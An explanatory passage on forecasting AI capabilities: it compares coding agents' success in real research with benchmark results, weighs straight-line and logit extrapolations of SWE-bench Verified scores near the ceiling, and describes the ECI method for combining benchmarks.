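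Coding agents appear less capable in everyday research than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often agents completed its researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks should succeed on well over half of the tasks in each group. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have given the agents different kinds of tasks as the models improved.

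In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that extrapolations of benchmark trends greatly overstate the length of real work that AI can do, and that the error is growing. He makes a strong case for the first claim but a weaker one for the second, since OpenAI's success on the shorter tasks still doubled in seven months. Hong's test also supports the first claim, as none of six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees.

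### Forecasting a benchmark near its ceiling

A straight line through percentage scores must eventually pass 100%. The usual remedy is to extend the trend in logits, which slows as the score rises. The best scores on SWE-bench Verified in August and November 2025 were 74.9% and 80.9%, and a forecaster could have extended them in either way:

| Date | Straight line | Trend in logits | Best score |
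|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2026 | 88.8% | 87.0% | 87.6% for public models, 93.9% for Mythos Preview |
| 13 August 2026 | 95.3% | 90.8% | 96.4% |

Two starting scores are too few for a serious forecast, but the comparison is still useful. The straight line was more accurate in August, although it would have reached an impossible 100% in early November. The logit trend missed by less than six points, but it predicted a failure rate of 9.2%, more than twice the actual 3.6%.

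A forecast that assumed a fixed ceiling would have been even worse. OpenAI's February 2026 audit implied that a model that failed every faulty task could score at most 83.6%, and models exceeded that score within two months. Forecasts should therefore treat an estimated ceiling as a range and include some probability that models will exceed it by guessing or recalling answers.

Forecasters also need to decide in advance what counts as a result. The highest score in a launch announcement can differ by several points from a score in a common harness, and a model available only to partners may or may not qualify. When scores are near the maximum, these choices can affect the outcome more than the next model's ability does. There is a good chance that nobody will run the test by the closing date, since Vals AI stopped testing new models on SWE-bench Verified.

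Combining many benchmarks avoids some of these problems. Ho, Denain and colleagues developed the method behind the ECI (*A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, 2025) because a single test can compare models only during the short time when they score well away from 0% and 100%. In simulated data, their method reliably detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. Real data would be messier, and the index keeps changing. By early July 2026, Epoch AI had just added 13 benchmarks to its collection, seven of which feed into the ECI (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). New results can shift the scores of older models, so a forecast of the ECI should state which edition of the index will be used to judge it.
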